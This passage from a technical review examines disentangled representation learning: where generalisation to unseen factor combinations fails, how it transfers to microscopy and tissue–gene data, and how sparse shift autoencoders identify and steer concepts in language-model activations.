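When the models failed, they usually got the position or colour right and the shape wrong, for instance by drawing an ellipse where the square should have been. The encoder contributed to these failures along with the decoder, because it gave the unseen squares codes that overlapped with those of familiar images. An encoder trained with labels to output the true factors had the same problem, so even perfect disentanglement on the training images doesn't prevent it. This agrees with what Mahon and colleagues found for a fully supervised model.

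Montero and colleagues attribute the pattern to whether the factors interact. Floor colour and wall colour affect different pixels, so a network can learn each one separately. Shape and position together determine whether a given pixel is white, so learning to recognise squares on the left teaches a network little about pixels on the right.

The explanation is probably incomplete. The horizontal and vertical positions of a circle also determine the same pixels, yet the model with one shape handled the missing centre. Träuble and colleagues found that codes for unseen combinations of object colour and size also extrapolated sensibly, though both factors affect the object's pixels. The failures in the table all involve shape. Shape being a discrete factor doesn't seem to be the reason, because models with discrete latent variables or a more flexible latent structure failed on the same kinds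 of combination.

Montero and colleagues cite a study by Schott and colleagues in which 17 learning approaches generalised moderately well on artificial datasets such as Shapes3D and much less well on realistic ones. The drop that Shen and colleagues found between renderings and photographs of the MPI3D rig fits this pattern.

This suggests that claims about a split latent space need the most testing when both blocks describe the same pixels. For example, if the shared block holds the object and the independent block holds the arm's position, both describe the same few pixels, and a good score on a random test set is weak evidence of performance on a known object in a new position. If the shared block holds only the background colour, it is much safer to infer performance on new combinations from that score.

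### Whether it carries over to data without known factors

Microscopy labs don't have a list of generative factors, let alone labels for them. But they can train a model on synthetic images where the factors are known and then adapt it.

#### Microscopy images

Dapueto, Pastore and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled representations of microscopy images*, tried this on plankton, yeast and human cells. They added textures and colours to dSprites and trained Ada-GVAE on pairs that differed in one factor. They then continued training the model on the real images as an ordinary β-VAE, without labels. The model's input was 768 features from a large pretrained vision network instead of pixels. They trained classifiers to predict the type of cell from the ten latent dimensions.

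| Dataset | Classes | Ten dimensions, from pixels | Ten dimensions, from pretrained features | All 768 features, no VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plankton (Lensless) | 10 | 75.5% | 94.6% | 99.5% |
| Plankton (WHOI15) | 15 | 49.3% | 63.2% | 97.2% |
| Yeast vacuoles | 4 | 62.8% | 90.0% | 97.5% |
| Human cells (Sipakmed) | 5 | 55.7% | 73.0% | 95.0% |

The VAE scored 5 to 34 percentage points lower than the features it was built on. Dapueto and colleagues describe this loss as a trade-off for interpretability, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of disentanglement, because the VAE also reduced the features from 768 dimensions to ten. Testing an ordinary ten-dimensional compression of the same features would show how much of the loss comes from the smaller size alone.

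The dimensions seemed to correspond to interpretable features. On the Lensless images, the dimension that had encoded scale on the synthetic data correlated at −0.91 with the measured area of each organism. The colour dimension correlated at −0.72 with average redness. The shape dimension matched a hand-computed measure of shape less well.

In a further test, Dapueto and colleagues left one species, *Arcella*, out of training. The classifier confidently labelled it as another species, *Euplotes*. In the latent dimensions, the two were close in colour and scale (average distances of 0.18 and 0.27) but far apart in shape and texture (1.42 and 0.95). From these distances, a biologist could see that the label was wrong and why, which is the kind of benefit people hope for from interpretable features.

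The disentanglement scores could be computed only on the synthetic images. After the model was adapted to each real dataset, its DCI on the synthetic images fell from 0.44 to between 0.33 and 0.41. Dapueto and colleagues say that the model preserved its disentanglement, which is fair for their preferred score, OMES (0.51 to 0.54, down from 0.55), but generous for DCI. Neither score shows that the factors are separate in the real images. The correlations with area and colour are better evidence of that, and anyone who can measure a few properties of their images can compute them.

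#### Paired tissue images and gene expression

*Disentangled Shared Representations Improve Morpho-Transcriptomic Integration* (Ostermaier, Ruyter and colleagues, 2026) uses real pairs that always share the same kind of information. Each pair combines a stained image of a tiny spot of tumour tissue with the gene activity in that spot. The data include 62,730 spots from seven colon cancer samples and 35,002 spots from ten samples of glioblastoma, a brain tumour.

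They compared models that have only a shared block with models that add independent blocks. The VAEs were MMVAE, which is unsplit, and two split models, MMVAE+ and the version with Märtens and Yau's restriction on which errors update the shared part. The contrastive models were CLIP, which is unsplit, and DisentangledSSL, which is split and penalizes differences between the two shared encodings with weight β. The shared block had 32 dimensions in every model.

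They tested the shared block by encoding one member of the pair and training a network to predict the other. The table gives results with 500 genes. The gene scores are average correlations over the 50 best-predicted genes, and the image scores are cosine similarities between predicted and real image features.

| Model | Split? | Colon: genes from image | Colon: image from genes | Brain: genes from image | Brain: image from genes |
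|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA on one kind of data | No | 0.514 | 0.607 | 0.469 | 0.407 |
| MMVAE | No | 0.486 | 0.599 | 0.500 | 0.426 |
| MMVAE+ | Yes | 0.508 | 0.608 | 0.510 | 0.444 |
| MMVAE+, restricted | Yes | 0.518 | 0.615 | 0.514 | 0.439 |
| CLIP | No | 0.534 | 0.620 | 0.501 | 0.444 |
| DisentangledSSL, β = 0.01 | Yes | 0.523 | 0.608 | 0.510 | 0.440 |
| DisentangledSSL, β = 0.1 | Yes | 0.465 | 0.609 | 0.448 | 0.384 |

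The evidence for splitting is strongest in comparisons between VAEs. The split VAEs had the higher average in 23 of 24 comparisons, which covered both tumours, both directions and three gene panel sizes. Most of the gains were small, and only three, all on the brain tumours, were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The lack of significant results for colon cancer means little, though, because with seven samples the test can't give a p-value below 0.016, which is rarely significant after such a correction.

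All eight significant differences among the contrastive models favoured CLIP, the unsplit model. Five of these involved the strongest penalty, which evidently also removed useful information. With a weaker penalty, DisentangledSSL sometimes did slightly better than CLIP, but not significantly. The paper's title therefore suggests a better result than its significant differences support.

On colon cancer, the simplest baseline, principal component analysis of the image features, predicted genes about as well as the best VAE, although it uses no pairs. On the brain tumours, the VAEs were clearly better.

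Ostermaier and colleagues also used the shared blocks to classify the colon tissue. Contrastive models did better than VAEs. Splitting helped the VAEs when a new classifier was trained for each kind of data, but it made some classifiers transfer less well from one kind to the other, particularly for tissue types that pathologists had identified by eye. These tests show whether the shared block is useful, which depended here on the model, the task and the strength of the penalty. They can't show that the split is correct, because nobody knows which properties of a tumour its image and its genes share.

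### Whether it helps with features in language models

A language model represents each piece of text as long vectors of numbers called activations. Researchers want to find directions in the space of these vectors that correspond to concepts, such as sentiment or tense, and then steer the model by adding such a direction to its activations. When there are no labels, the usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, which turns each activation vector into a much longer one that is mostly zeros, in the hope that each non-zero entry (a feature) stands for one concept. As with a VAE trained on single images, nothing guarantees that it finds the true concepts and not mixtures of them.

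*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) applies the remedy used for images and takes its model of pairs directly from Locatello and colleagues. Two texts form a pair if they differ in several unknown concepts but not in all of them. For example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in three concepts and share two.

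The method assumes that activations are a linear function of the concepts. Subtracting one text's activations from the other's then cancels everything the two share. A sparse shift autoencoder learns to reconstruct these differences from a few changes, with a limit on the average number per pair.

The limit on the average number of non-zero changes picks out the right axes. Suppose pairs change only the first of two concepts, only the second, or both, equally often. A pair has 4/3 non-zero changes on average on the true axes, but every pair has two on axes rotated by 45 degrees. A limit of 4/3 therefore rules out the rotated axes.

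Joshi and colleagues prove that the method recovers each concept that varies, up to order and scale, if the limit equals the true average number of concepts that change per pair, the activations have at least as many dimensions as there are varying concepts, and the pairs are diverse enough. Diverse enough means that, for any two concepts, each sometimes changes without the other, which is the same condition the MPI3D pairs had to meet. The concepts may be correlated, and nearly all of them may change in every pair.

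The theorem also assumes that the sizes of the changes vary continuously, which is doubtful for many concepts in language. For example, if tense and voice have two values each, a change in either is always +1 or −1. A pair that changes both gives (1, 1) or (1, −1), up to sign, and each of these has only one non-zero coordinate on axes rotated by 45 degrees. If more than half of the pairs change both concepts, the changes are sparser on the rotated axes than on the true ones, and the method selects the wrong axes.

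#### Good scores and poor steering

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested whether good disentanglement scores predict good steering. They generated 382,459 training sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and controlled how often chosen values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder, including the sparse shift version, on activations from two small language models, Pythia-70M (2023) and Gemma-2-2B (2024).

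Sparse shift autoencoders were the best or close to the best at recovering concepts among the methods without labels, and their scores did not fall as the correlation between two concept values rose to 1. Linear probes trained with labels did better than all the autoencoders up to a correlation of about 0.9, so someone who already knows which concepts to look for should use labels.

Every kind of autoencoder scored high on DCI disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, and low on completeness. So most features responded to one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, and a probe generally needed about ten of them to reach its best accuracy. The high disentanglement may be partly an artefact of having far more features than the four concepts, as it probably was for raw pixels.

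Mueller and colleagues then steered the models with the top feature for each concept, which often changed several concepts at once. A feature that responds only to past tense when the model reads a sentence can still change sentiment when someone adds it to the activations, because later layers use that direction in ways the score doesn't measure. The VAE whose dimension 4 predicted size without controlling it had the same problem.

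They also found that the effects of different features hardly interacted, but this doesn't show that each feature controls only one concept. For example, one feature might make the text more positive and more formal, while another makes it more scientific and more formal. If steering with both adds the two effects, the features don't interact, even though each changes two concepts. Checking whether a feature controls only one concept requires measuring every labelled concept when that feature changes.
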